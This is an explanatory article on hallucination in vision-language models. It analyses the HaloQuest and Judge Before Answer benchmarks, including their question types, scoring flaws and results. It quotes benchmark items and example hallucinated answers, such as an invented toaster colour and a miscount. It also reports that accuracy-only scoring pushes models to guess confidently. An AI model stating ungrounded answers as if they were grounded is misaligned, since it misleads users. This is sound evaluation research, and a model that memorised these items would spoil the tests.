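# False premises, missing context and hard-to-see detail: three ways vision-language models come to hallucinate

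## How a model answers questions about an image, and what counts as hallucination

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes an image and text and replies in words. Someone might give it a photograph of a menu and ask which dishes contain nuts, or a chart and ask which year had the highest sales. Sometimes the model sounds as confident as when it is correct but gives an answer that nothing in the image or text supports, which researchers call hallucination.

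Some questions provoke hallucination more than others. Wang, Bingham and colleagues (2024) sorted these questions into three kinds in *HaloQuest*, a benchmark of questions about images: questions that assume something the image contradicts, questions that the image cannot settle, and questions whose answer is visible but hard to make out. It is less clear whether these are three separate failures, each with its own cause and remedy, or one failure that shows up in three ways. If they are separate, a fix for one kind of question could do nothing for another, or make it worse.

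### From pixels to words

Suppose a photograph of a kitchen shows the whole counter, with a kettle and a loaf of bread side by side on it. There is no toaster. A fridge stands to one side with its door shut. Seven mugs hang from hooks under a shelf, and one of them hides most of its neighbor.

To answer a question about this photograph, a model first cuts the image into a grid of small squares called patches. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of these models, gives 16 by 16 pixels as an example patch size. With patches that size, an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 patches, and a mug in the background may take up only two or three of them.

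A vision encoder then turns each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers. The encoder is usually a transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies language models, and it adjusts each patch's vector based on all the other patches. As *ConvCue* (2026) describes it, each vector still corresponds to a place in the image but may also carry information about the surroundings. For example, the vector for a patch of shiny metal can reflect that the metal is part of a kettle.

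A connector, a small network usually called a projector, then converts the encoder's vectors into the format the language model uses for words. Some projectors also merge neighboring vectors, which saves computation but can lose fine detail.

Finally, the language model receives one long sequence made up of the image vectors and the vectors for the words of the question. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write this step as

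p(a | x, q) = f(a | [Z; emb(q)])

Here x is the image, q is the question and a is the answer. Z stands for the converted image vectors, emb(q) for the word vectors of the question, and f for the language model. The square brackets mean that the two sequences are joined end to end. The language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the answer is complete.

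Nothing in this last step separates words that rest on the image from words that rest on patterns in text. Both come out as probabilities from the same network, and that network is usually by far the largest part of the system. In the one that Lee and colleagues built, the language model has 743 billion parameters, the encoder about 400 million and the projector 50 million. They left the language model, GLM-5.2, exactly as its text-only training had left it, and trained only the projector. (Most developers now train the encoder and the language model together on images and text, so this is an extreme case.)

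Lee and colleagues also ran their tests with the images removed. On MMMU, a set of university-level exam questions that come with figures, GLM-5.2 scored 71.4% with the figures and 63.6% without them. Random guessing would have scored 26.4%, so the model can apparently answer many of these questions from their wording and general knowledge. On six tasks from BLINK, a test of basic visual skills such as judging which of two points is closer, the model scored 50.9% with the image and 41.7% without it, which is about the same as chance.

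A model's language prior is what it predicts from text alone, before it uses the image. This prior is often useful. A model that had not learned what kitchens usually contain would have a harder time identifying a half-hidden mug. But the model can give a wrong answer when the image departs from the usual pattern and the answer still follows it.

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced CHAIR, which measures the share of objects in a caption that are absent from the picture. It found that between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions included at least one such object. One caption, for example, added a fork to a plate of broccoli. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced POPE, which replaces captions with yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present. An early model, LLaVA,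 answered "yes" about 95% of the time on a set where half the correct answers were "no." *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) still uses CHAIR, and *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) still uses POPE, but both measures cover only the presence or absence of objects.

### Three questions about the kitchen

An answer is grounded if the image and text that the model received support it. A hallucination is an ungrounded answer stated as if it were grounded. Abstention means declining to answer because the evidence does not settle the question. The kitchen photograph gives one example of each kind of difficult question:

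| Question | Kind | Right response | Hallucinated response |
|---|---|---|---|
| What color is the toaster next to the kettle? | False premise | Correct it: there is no toaster; the thing next to the kettle is a loaf of bread. | "Silver." |
| Is there any milk in the fridge? | Insufficient context | Decline: the door is shut, and a photograph with the door open would settle it. | "Yes, there is a carton in the door." |
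| How many mugs hang under the shelf? | Visual challenge | Answer: seven. | "Six." |

No single policy gets all three questions right. A model that declined every hard question would handle the milk question well but fail on the mugs, since the photograph does contain the answer. It would also do badly on the toaster question, because "I can't tell what color it is" avoids inventing a color but leaves the user thinking there is a toaster.

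The questions about the toaster and the milk are easy to confuse because neither object appears in the photograph. But the photograph shows the place where the toaster would be, which has bread in it instead, and does not show the inside of the fridge, where the milk would be. If the photographer had cropped the picture just to the right of the kettle, the toaster question would also have had insufficient context. A model therefore has to work out both what the image shows and which parts of the scene it covers.

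Published definitions of hallucination differ in ways that affect these examples. *OmniHallu* (2026) counts an output as hallucinated if it contains any claim that contradicts the input or lacks support in it. *HalluScope* (2026) also includes conflicts with established knowledge about the world. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) is stricter. It requires a claim to be false by the standard the task sets, and it puts claims that nobody can check in a separate category, "unknown."

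The claim about the carton of milk contradicts nothing in the photograph, so Liu and colleagues would mark it as unknown if the photograph is the standard, but it counts as a hallucination under the *OmniHallu* definition. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) had already drawn a similar distinction between intrinsic object hallucinations, which the image contradicts, such as the silver toaster, and extrinsic ones, which the image cannot confirm, such as the milk. For questions about images, the broader definition seems more useful, because a person who skips the shop on the strength of that carton has been misled whether or not the claim turns out to be true. A labeled guess such as "I can't see inside, but most people keep some" is different because it doesn't claim to be based on the image.

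The miscount is also hard to classify. It fits the definition of hallucination because the image does not support "six" and the model states it as if it did. Some people, though, would call it an error of perception and keep the word "hallucination" for things made up from nothing. Nobody can tell from the answer alone whether the model failed to pick out the hidden mug or gave a typical number for a set of mugs.

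### How this differs from hallucination in text

When a text-only model answers from memory, the input contains nothing to check the answer against. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Marking those answers requires knowing his actual birthday from another source.

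Kalai and colleagues also explain why this sort of error is hard to avoid. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can get one right only if it has learned that particular fact. They show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, we should expect a model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays after its initial training. This argument doesn't directly apply to the mugs. The training data doesn't record how many hang in this kitchen, and it doesn't need to, because the answer is judged against the image.

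False premises also work differently with images. Liu and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that Freedonia lies on the east coast above New York, and then asks for its capital. A model can correct this user just by knowing that Freedonia is a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film. The premise of the toaster question is plausible, because kitchens often have toasters and toasters often stand next to kettles. To catch the mistake, the model also has to check the photograph.

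The image and the text can also disagree. Suppose a user writes "There are eight mugs under the shelf" and then asks how many there are. The text supports eight, the image supports seven, and a language prior might favor six. *VTK-Bench* (Lu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 sets of test items built on this principle. One example asks how many propellers a drone has, when four is the usual number, the picture shows a different number, and the accompanying text gives a third. The model's answer indicates which source it followed. The benchmark counts an item only if the model gives the usual answer when asked with no picture and answers correctly when all three sources agree.

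Of the 11 open models tested, the best, Gemma-4-31B, followed the image in 79.7% of cases, its prior in 18.2% and the text in 2.1%. The smallest, Qwen3-VL-2B, followed the image in only 17.9%, its prior in 42.5% and the text in 39.6%. In every model except Qwen3-VL-2B, errors from the prior exceeded errors from the text by more than ten percentage points. Within a model family, larger models mostly avoided repeating the misleading text, but they were less successful at avoiding errors from the prior.

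These figures probably overstate the role of the prior somewhat. The usual answer is always option A in the conflict items, so any general preference for the first option counts as reliance on the prior. A model can also pass the check where all sources agree without using the picture. Some of the "four propellers" answers may therefore come from models that could not count the propellers and fell back on the usual number. Still, the experiment shows that misleading text and prior expectation are different influences, and that one can strongly affect a model's answers while the other has little effect.

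An input can also be missing, as when an upload fails and the model receives a question about a photograph without the photograph. Lee and colleagues showed, in runs without images, that a language model can still produce plausible answers, although their test was multiple-choice and so called for an answer.

The contrast with text is limited, because text-only models are often given source material too. Liu and colleagues describe a model that summarizes a news article about a company whose revenue missed analysts' expectations, and writes that the company exceeded them. The article is the standard for the summary, just as the photograph is the standard for answers about the mugs. Contradicting a source is close to the original meaning of "hallucination", which, according to Liu and colleagues, first referred to machine translations that had nothing to do with the source sentence and only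 later came to include false statements about the world. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) makes a similar distinction, scoring answers from memory separately from answers based on a given document. Its image questions combine the two, since they require both visual evidence and world knowledge.

The mug question has an equivalent in text. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK," and in ten attempts it answered 2 or 3, although the word in the question has only one. The model receives the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K) rather than letter by letter, much as a vision-language model receives a picture of mugs as patches rather than as individual mugs. A model that reasons step by step can spell the word out and count correctly, which suggests that the information was recoverable from the chunks.

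### Why a model guesses

Kalai and colleagues also suggest a general reason why models give confident answers when they could admit uncertainty. Developers compare and select models by benchmark scores, and most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit.

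Under this scoring, any guess that has a chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Suppose the overlapping mugs leave a model with a 40% chance of being right if it answers "seven." Its expected score is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4, while "I can't tell" scores 0.

Their proposed remedy is to put a confidence threshold t in the instructions and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with "I don't know" still worth zero. A model with probability p of being right then expects

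p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so answering pays only above the stated threshold. For a model with a 40% chance of being right about the mugs, and another with an 80% chance, the expected scores for answering are as follows:

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at p = 0.4 | Expected score at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
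| 0 (ordinary accuracy) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

A later experiment demonstrates the incentive. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had four leading models answer 4,326 factual questions twice each and abstain whenever the two answers were inconsistent. This reduced both errors and accuracy. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the share of correct answers fell from 71% to 61%, so the version that abstained would look worse on an ordinary leaderboard. With one point off for each error, its score rose from 0.43 to 0.52. The other three models also had lower accuracy but higher scores when errors were penalized.

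Those were text questions, and the account fits some of the three kitchen questions better than others. It fits the milk question best. Most fridges contain milk, so "yes" is a reasonable guess, and a model that developers have selected on tests where a reasonable guess scores better than admitting ignorance will tend to answer "yes." The account fits the toaster question less well, because the right response is to correct the premise, and a penalty that only encourages "I don't know" does not teach a model to check the premise. How well it fits the mug question depends on whether the model's confidence tracks its accuracy. A model that misses the hidden mug completely and puts 95% on "six" will answer "six" at every threshold in the table.

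## HaloQuest: one benchmark with three kinds of question

HaloQuest includes both kinds of question in a single test, so researchers can use it to find out whether a model that describes a nonexistent toaster is also likely to miscount mugs. Wang and colleagues at Columbia University and Google DeepMind released it in July 2024 to measure hallucination and to help train models not to hallucinate. It has 7,748 questions about 3,157 images. Of these, 608 questions about 375 images are for evaluation, and the other 7,140 questions are for training.

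### How the questions came about

HaloQuest has 3,202 questions about real photographs, sampled at random from the public collection Open Images, and 4,546 about pictures from online galleries of two image generators, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. Annotators kept images that were interesting or unusual but still made sense to a person, such as one of a golden retriever wearing newspaper pages as a cape. Wang and colleagues chose generated images mainly for their variety and low cost, but strange scenes are also useful for testing hallucination, because a model can rely less on its language prior when a picture differs from what text usually describes.

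Crowdworkers then wrote two questions for each image, with three acceptable answers to each. One question had to be impossible to answer from the image, and the other had to ask about a subtle detail with a clear answer in the image. Language models wrote more questions. They produced a detailed and often inaccurate description of an image and broke it into short statements, which human annotators marked as true or false. The models then turned each marked statement into a question with an answer.

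In the last step, filtering, existing models answered the draft questions, and experienced annotators read the questions alongside those answers. The annotators discarded or rewrote questions that seemed too easy, and flagged answers that were ambiguous or made no sense.

The result is three categories, which the published version by Wang and colleagues illustrates with examples like these:

| Category | Definition | Example | Accepted answer | Questions for evaluation |
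|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | The question assumes something that the image directly contradicts. | What color is the flag on top of the building? | There is no flag. | 304 |
| Visually challenging | The answer takes a close understanding of details, such as counting, spatial relations or partly hidden areas. | What is the last letter on the sign? | D | 183 |
| Insufficient context | The image alone cannot settle the answer. | How many wheels are on the back side of the camper? | We can't see all sides of the camper. | 121 |

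### Marking free-form answers

Models answer these questions in their own words, so a response such as "I don't see a flag up there" has to be compared with an accepted answer such as "There is no flag." Human raters did this for all the main experiments. Wang and colleagues also built an automatic judge from Google's language model Gemini. It writes down the main point of the model's response, then the main point of the accepted answer, and checks whether the two agree.

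One example asks for the color of a lion in a picture that has no lion. The model replies at length about giraffes and birds at sunset, and mentions that it sees no lion. The judge correctly reduces this to "There is no lion in the image" and accepts it. In another, a model answers "yes" when asked if a bee is perched on a flower. There is no bee, so the judge rejects the answer. A plain "no" would probably fail too, because the simplest version of the judge's instructions rules out "yes," "no" and "nothing" for such questions, since each suggests that the bee exists.

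The judge agreed with human raters on 95.3% of responses, compared with 93.4% for a version that had only a plain text prompt. Most of the models did badly, and the raters marked only about 23% of all responses as correct, so a judge that rejected everything would have agreed with them about 77% of the time. The judge did much better than that, but its task was easier than the 95.3% figure suggests.

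The judge was also less reliable for some questions than for others. On insufficient-context questions, human raters accepted 80.6% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o, while the judge accepted 68.7%. For MiniGPT4 13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, the judge accepted more than the raters did, 51.2% against 36.4%. The simplest version of the judge's instructions also included a rule to reject any response saying that it "cannot provide an answer," which is close to the right response when context is missing. If the final version kept that rule, it might explain the gap for GPT-4o, but not the one for MiniGPT4.

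A smaller concern is that Gemini was used to score its own successor. According to the project page by Wang and colleagues, the judge was Gemini 1.0 Pro. It scored Gemini 1.5 Pro 1.8 points higher than the human raters did, GPT-4 1.7 points lower and GPT-4o 4.9 points lower. The human ratings put the three models in the same order, so the choice of judge does not explain Gemini 1.5 Pro's lead. All scores below are from human raters.

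### The border between a false premise and missing context

Crowdworkers wrote questions that could not be answered from the image, without separate instructions for false-premise and insufficient-context questions. Wang and colleagues sorted the questions into these two categories afterwards.

The instruction to workers blurs the line between missing context and false premises. Workers could ask for a fact that a visible object doesn't reveal, such as the name of a building, and those questions clearly lack context. They could also ask about something that isn't visible at all, either because it is "hidden or cropped" or because similar pictures would usually contain it. For the kitchen photograph, questions about milk and questions about toasters would both fit this instruction.

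The labels show some of this confusion. In a copy of the evaluation set on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, one question asks about the shoes of a woman in a red dress. The accepted answer is that her shoes are not visible, and the label is "insufficient context." A question about the shoes of a person in a suit, which are also not visible, is labeled "false premises." So is a question about the eyes of an astronaut, which the picture doesn't show, although a question about the eyes of a woman who has them closed is labeled "insufficient context." By the benchmark's own definitions, all four questions lack context, since nothing in the pictures suggests that the person in the suit has no shoes on or that the astronaut has no eyes.

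The training set has the same problem. In a copy on Hugging Face, the first hundred entries include the question "What type of shoes is the woman wearing?" twice, about two different pictures. Both sets of accepted answers mean that the shoes are outside the picture, but the entries have different labels.

Most labels seem correct. Of the first 84 unanswerable questions in the evaluation set, 75 are labeled as false-premise, and nearly all of those ask about something absent from the image, like a dog in a picture without dogs. These 84 may not be typical, because they all come from the start of the file and use generated images. A handful of wrong labels would noticeably change the insufficient-context category, because it has only 121 questions.

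Confusion about the accepted answer is more serious than a wrong label, which only moves a question from one column of the results to another, because it can cause a right response to be marked wrong. *FaithSCAN* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to detect hallucinations, uses a HaloQuest question about the color of a girl's earrings. The accepted answer is that she isn't wearing any. A model replied that the earrings "are not visible," which the study presents as an unfaithful answer. That is defensible if the picture shows her bare ears, since the reply implies that she has earrings somewhere. But the training set has a question with the same wording about another girl, and its accepted answers include both that she isn't wearing earrings and that they are not visible. The benchmark's accepted answers are therefore inconsistent about whether "absent" and "out of sight"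 are different answers.

Two labels look swapped in some of the machine-written questions. Among the last 40 questions of the training set, which is in another file on Hugging Face, every question with the answer "yes" is labeled "false premises" and every question with the answer "no" is labeled "visual challenge." For example, "Does the image show a robot in a city at night?" is labeled "false premises," although the image does show that. This doesn't affect the evaluation scores, but anyone who trains a model on one category at a time should check what is in it.

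### What the models scored in 2024

Wang and colleagues tested 13 open models and three closed ones without any training on HaloQuest. The table gives the percentage of answers that human raters accepted for seven of them:

| Model | False premise | Visually challenging | Insufficient context | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 13B | 2.3 | 30.6 | 2.5 | 10.9 |
| BLIP2 12B | 16.8 | 35.5 | 9.9 | 21.1 |
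| InstructBLIP 12B | 28.4 | 33.3 | 6.6 | 25.5 |
| MiniGPT4 13B | 16.2 | 10.4 | 36.4 | 18.7 |
| GPT-4 | 64.7 | 46.9 | 80.6 | 62.9 |
| GPT-4o | 68.5 | 58.3 | 80.6 | 68.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.4 | 57.3 | 91.0 | 76.1 |

Two rows of the full results have errors. The row for InstructBLIP 8B repeats the category scores of InstructBLIP 12B with the last two categories swapped. These scores imply an overall score of about 22.8%, but the stated score is 25.0%. The row also lists 33.3% for insufficient context, which is impossible with 121 questions but matches 61 correct answers to the 183 visually challenging questions. In the row for BEiT-3, the best open model, the category scores imply an overall score of 24.9%, but the stated score is 35.9%, which agrees with the separate scores for real and generated images.

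Of the three kinds of question, the visually challenging ones, which ask about hard-to-see details, were where most open models did best and closed models did worst. Excluding InstructBLIP 8B, this was true of 11 of the 12 open models (including LLaVA) and all three closed models (including Gemini 1.5 Pro).

All three closed models scored higher than every open model on the visually challenging questions. The order of the categories reversed because their lead was much larger on the other two. GPT-4 outscored LLaVA by 16 points on visually challenging questions, 62 on false-premise questions and 78 on insufficient-context questions.

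LLaVA's low scores in two categories are what we should expect from a model that answers whatever it is asked. Such a model fails every false-premise and insufficient-context question, regardless of what it sees. We can illustrate this with two hypothetical models, one that perceives every image perfectly but never challenges a question, and another that ignores the image and always replies that the thing in question isn't visible.

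| Imaginary model | False premise | Visually challenging | Insufficient context | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect eyesight, never objects | 0 | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Never looks, always objects | up to 100 | 0 | up to 100 | up to 70 |

The blind model would score slightly below 70% in practice, because its stock reply doesn't fit questions such as "What is the name of this city?", but it could still beat the model with perfect eyesight by a wide margin. The overall score therefore depends more on how readily a model objects to a question than on how well it sees.

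The visually challenging score is a mixture too. Suppose a model objects to an answerable question with probability b, and when it does answer, it is right with probability s. Its score is then

(1 − b) × s

GPT-4's score of 46.9% could come from a model that never objects needlessly and reads the image correctly 47% of the time. It could equally come from one that objects to 30% of answerable questions and reads the image correctly in 67% of the rest. HaloQuest reports only the product, so 47% is a minimum for GPT-4's s. LLaVA's s is probably close to 31%, because a model that hardly ever objects to trick questions probably hardly ever objects to fair ones.

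There is some evidence that willingness to object is more than one trait. InstructBLIP 12B handled 28.4% of false-premise questions correctly but only 6.6% of insufficient-context questions, while MiniGPT4 13B showed the reverse, with 16.2% and 36.4%. These gaps are too large to be chance. If objecting were a single habit, a model that was good at one category should have been good at the other. Answering style may explain part of the difference, though. A model that tends to give one-word answers will say "no" where the expected answer is "there is no bee," and a wordier model has more chances to mention that something is unclear.

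### How precise the scores are

The open models answered all 608 evaluation questions. The closed models saw only images without people, and Wang and colleagues do not say how many questions that left. Their percentages allow a good guess. All 18 category scores for the closed models, nine from human raters and nine from the judge, fit totals of 184 false-premise, 96 visually challenging and 67 insufficient-context questions. Together these make 347, or 57% of the evaluation set. (The scores for real and generated images fit a total of 348, so one question may have gone missing somewhere.)

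With those totals, each percentage can be turned back into a number of correct answers. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals, calculated with Wilson's method, which roughly means the true success rates that would be compatible with the count:

| Model | False premise, of 184 | Visually challenging, of 96 | Insufficient context, of 67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 119 (58–71%) | 45 (37–57%) | 54 (70–88%) |
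| GPT-4o | 126 (61–75%) | 56 (48–68%) | 54 (70–88%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 148 (74–86%) | 55 (47–67%) | 61 (82–96%) |

For all three models, the intervals for insufficient context and visual challenge do not overlap, so that part of the reversal looks reliable. The difference between false premises and visual challenges is clear for Gemini 1.5 Pro, narrow for GPT-4 and uncertain for GPT-4o. Differences between models are often less certain. For example, Gemini's lead over GPT-4 on insufficient context is seven questions. The intervals also somewhat understate the uncertainty, because many images have more than one question and a model that misreads an image may get all of them wrong.

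Leaving out images of people also changed the content of the test. Many false-premise questions ask about a person's earrings, hat or necklace, and the closed models presumably faced none of those. The published results don't show whether this made the test easier or harder for them. The choice of images can't plausibly explain the 62-point gap between LLaVA and GPT-4, but smaller gaps between open and closed models are less reliable.

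The correlations that Wang and colleagues report are less informative than they look. Across models, scores on real and generated images correlate at 0.97, and scores from the judge and the human raters correlate at 0.99. But the models' overall scores range from 6.9% to 76.1%, and when models differ that much, almost any two reasonable measures will rank them similarly. An individual model can still do better on one kind of image than the other. BEiT-3 scored 26.3% on real images and 41.2% on generated ones.

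### Limits of the design

HaloQuest's biggest gap is that it doesn't pair its false-premise questions with answerable versions. It asks for the color of a hat on a cat that has no hat, but it doesn't ask the same question about a similar cat with one. A model that answers "The cat isn't wearing a hat" may be using the image, or it may have learned that questions like this usually have false premises.

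A few images happen to have two similar questions, only one of which has a false premise. One picture in the evaluation set comes with the questions "Is her necklace gold or silver?" and "Is her hair straight or curly?" She is not wearing a necklace, and her hair is straight. A model has to look at the picture to reliably get both right, because always picking one of the options fails the necklace question and always objecting to the premise fails the hair question. But Wang and colleagues do not score questions in pairs, and most pairs on the same image are much less alike than these.

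Other benchmarks handle this differently. *HallusionBench*, which divides errors into language hallucination and visual illusion, builds control groups into its questions. *KnowHal* (2026) reports accuracy separately for positive and negative questions, and always gives both figures with its summary hallucination score. This makes it harder for a model to look good just by objecting more often.

HaloQuest also doesn't measure how often models hallucinate in ordinary use, because annotators saw models' answers and then removed or rewrote questions that seemed too easy. LLaVA's score of 2.3% on false premises means that it nearly always failed on questions designed and selected to fool models like it. This filtering may also have been unfair to some models. Wang and colleagues do not name the models they used for it, and if any of those models was also evaluated on the final benchmark, it faced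 questions chosen partly because of its own mistakes.

Selecting for difficulty also tends to collect faulty questions, since a question with a wrong accepted answer looks very hard. *MMGist* (2026) ran 12 models on 23,250 questions from 18 vision-language benchmarks and found 695 that no model answered correctly. A manual check found that about 193 of these (27.8%) were defective. Some had wrong labels, and others were ambiguous or lacked the evidence for an answer. HaloQuest used human reviewers to catch such cases, and Wang and colleagues corrected a few accepted answers after noticing disagreements between the judge and the raters. Some doubtful items remain. One, classed as a false-premise question, asks whether a man is smiling or frowning when he is doing neither.

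The last category, visually challenging questions, is something of a catch-all. Wang and colleagues say these questions require close attention to detail, but also describe them as "otherwise challenging to answer correctly." They include counting the buttons on a jacket, reading the last letter of a sign, telling a stool from a chair, and saying what a lion has on its face (glasses). *Preemptive Hallucination Reduction* (2025) used the first 1,000 visually challenging questions, classing 593 as identifying objects and the rest as about either quantities or colors. A model could fail on the buttons because it can't count and on the sign because the letters are too small, and a single score for the category wouldn't distinguish between these failures.

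### Newer models

A search found no HaloQuest scores by category for models from 2025 or 2026. Researchers still use the questions, but mostly for other purposes. Tong and colleagues ran a newer open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on the full evaluation set, but their results measure how well their detector spots the model's errors.

Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026), in *HALP*, tested eight open models on 10,000 questions, 2,784 of them from HaloQuest and the rest from five other benchmarks. They, too, were studying how to predict hallucinations, and they sorted the questions by different categories, such as objects and relationships. Their figures still give a rough upper limit on one model's hallucination rate on HaloQuest. Qwen2.5-VL-7B hallucinated on about 578 of the 10,000 questions, so even if all of those came from HaloQuest, its rate there would be 21%. By comparison, the best open model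 of 2024 failed on 64% of the evaluation questions.

The two figures are not directly comparable. Kogilathota and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge with deliberately lenient criteria, and most of their HaloQuest questions must have come from the training set, since the evaluation set has only 608. The training set includes machine-written yes-or-no questions, which may well be easier. Even so, a difference of this size suggests that the 2024 scores for open models are well out of date, though we can't tell from it which of the three categories improved.

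## Judge Before Answer: questions that assume something false about the image

The question "What color is the cat's collar?" assumes that there is a cat and that it is wearing a collar. Linguists call such an assumption a presupposition. If someone asks "Is the cat's collar red?", both "yes" and "no" imply that there is a collar, so a person who can see that the cat's neck is bare has to say there is no collar instead of answering yes or no.

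People often accept presuppositions without comment so that a conversation can go on, which the philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker described as accommodation. For example, if a colleague says she has to pick up her sister, listeners assume she has one. Leading questions rely on this habit. *PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites 1975 work in which the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus found that asking people a question that presupposed an object made them more likely to report later that they had seen it, even when it was absent.

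A model that describes the missing collar may have failed to see that the cat's neck is bare, failed to check the question against the image, or detected the false premise and gone along with it anyway. HaloQuest's unpaired questions can't separate these explanations, but some other datasets do better.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers have studied false-premise questions about images since at least 2016, when Ray, Christie and colleagues published *Question Relevance in VQA*. Visual question answering (VQA) systems at the time always gave an answer, even if the question had nothing to do with the picture. A system asked for the capital of Argentina might reply "fire hydrant." Ray and colleagues paired images with random questions from an existing dataset and asked people whether each question applied to its image. The question did not apply in 79% of the 10,793 pairs.

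They then tried to detect the bad pairs automatically. Their best method generated a question that would suit the image and compared it with the one asked. It was right 74.6% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Methods based on the answering model's uncertainty did worse, at 59.7% and 64.2%. This makes sense because a model can be quite sure that toasters are silver even when the picture contains no toaster.

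Ray and colleagues also had people compare a system that objected to irrelevant questions with one that always answered. People preferred the objecting system in 65.8% of comparisons and the other in 1.6%. This result probably overstates the benefit for ordinary users, since about 82% of the questions in the trial were irrelevant.

Randomly pairing questions with images mostly produces crude mismatches, such as a question about a girl's clothes and a picture with no girl. More recent datasets use false premises that could easily have been true. Hu and colleagues built FalseQA, a 2023 benchmark of text-only false-premise questions. According to *Judge Before Answer* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025), FalseQA showed that language models can recognize some false premises but often fail to refute them explicitly.

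### How Judge Before Answer makes its questions

Li and colleagues, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, released their dataset in October 2025. It uses photographs from Visual Genome, a public collection, and two AI models write the questions. For the kitchen photograph from earlier, the process might go like this:

1. **Extract a premise.** Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a vision-language model, receives the photograph and a type of premise to look for, such as a number. It returns "seven mugs." If it finds nothing of that type, it returns "NO" and the process moves on to another image or type.
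2. **Caption it.** The same model writes a short caption that includes the premise: "Seven mugs hang from hooks under a shelf."
3. **Swap it.** Qwen3-32B, a language model that works only with text, replaces the premise with a false one, "five mugs."
4. **Ask about something else.** Qwen3-32B writes a question that mentions the false premise in passing: "What do the five mugs under the shelf hang from?" It also writes questions that keep the true premise, such as "What do the seven mugs under the shelf hang from?"

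The last step makes this a test of presupposition, because the question about hooks, unlike "How many mugs are there?", draws attention away from the number of mugs.

The model that swaps the premise never sees the photograph, so it can't check that the new premise is false. If the caption mentioned a blue mug and the model changed it to a green one, the question would be valid whenever the photograph also showed a green mug. Judge Before Answer describes the process as fully automated and reports no human check of the labels.

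They sort the premises into 13 types at three levels:

| Level | Types of premise | A false premise about the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | Entity existence, visual attributes, numerical attributes, state attributes, textual content, symbolic meaning | "the five mugs under the shelf" |
| Cognitive | Spatial relations, interaction relations, part–whole relations, emotional state, scene | "the loaf on top of the kettle" |
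| Reasoning | Logical relations, commonsense knowledge | "the kettle, which is for toasting bread" |

Some of these false-premise questions overlap with HaloQuest's other categories. A question that wrongly assumes there are five mugs is also a visual challenge, because the model has to count the mugs, including the half-hidden one, to reject the premise.

### What the three measures count

Li and colleagues treat each response as a verdict on whether the premise is true or false, and they report three measures. The counts below would produce the scores of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best of the four models they tested without extra training:

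| | Model flags the premise | Model lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise is false | 320 | 180 | 500 |
| Premise is true | 61 | 439 | 500 |
| Total | 381 | 619 | 1,000 |

- **False Premise Coverage (FPC)** is the share of all verdicts that are correct: (320 + 439) / 1,000 = 75.9%.
- **False Premise Detection Precision (FPDP)** is the share of flagged questions that really had a false premise: 320 / 381 = 84.0%.
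- **True Premise Identification Rate (TPIR)** is the share of questions the model let pass that really had a true premise: 439 / 619 = 70.9%.

None of the three measures directly gives the share of false premises that the model caught, which here is 320 out of 500 (64%), or the share of true premises that it accepted, which is 439 out of 500 (88%). The names are easy to misread because "coverage" sounds like the first share and "identification rate" like the second.

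The printed formula for FPC also seems to contain a mistake. It adds up all the verdicts without checking whether they are right, which would give every model 100%. The published scores do fit ordinary accuracy on a set where half the premises are false, and the counts above rely on that reading. The same reading makes it possible to estimate how many false premises each model caught:

| Model | FPC | FPDP | TPIR | False premises caught (estimate) | True premises wrongly flagged (estimate) |
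|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 62.4 | 82.7 | 57.6 | 31% | 7% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 65.9 | 72.9 | 62.2 | 51% | 19% |
| InternVL3-8B | 72.0 | 84.0 | 66.3 | 54% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.9 | 84.0 | 70.9 | 64% | 12% |

LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL-7B had almost the same precision, but Qwen detected about twice as many false premises. LLaVA-OneVision rarely flagged a premise as false, though it was usually right when it did.

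Qwen's lead needs some caution because Qwen models also built the test. If Qwen2.5-VL-72B misread a photograph, its mistake became the "true" premise, and a smaller model from the same family may be more likely than others to make the same mistake. The lead over InternVL3-8B is also only 3.9 points. Li and colleagues print a margin of ±0.04 for both models, which probably means four percentage points. (Reinforcement learning on the dataset raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 79.5%.)

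The scores by level are less intuitive. These are the FPC figures:

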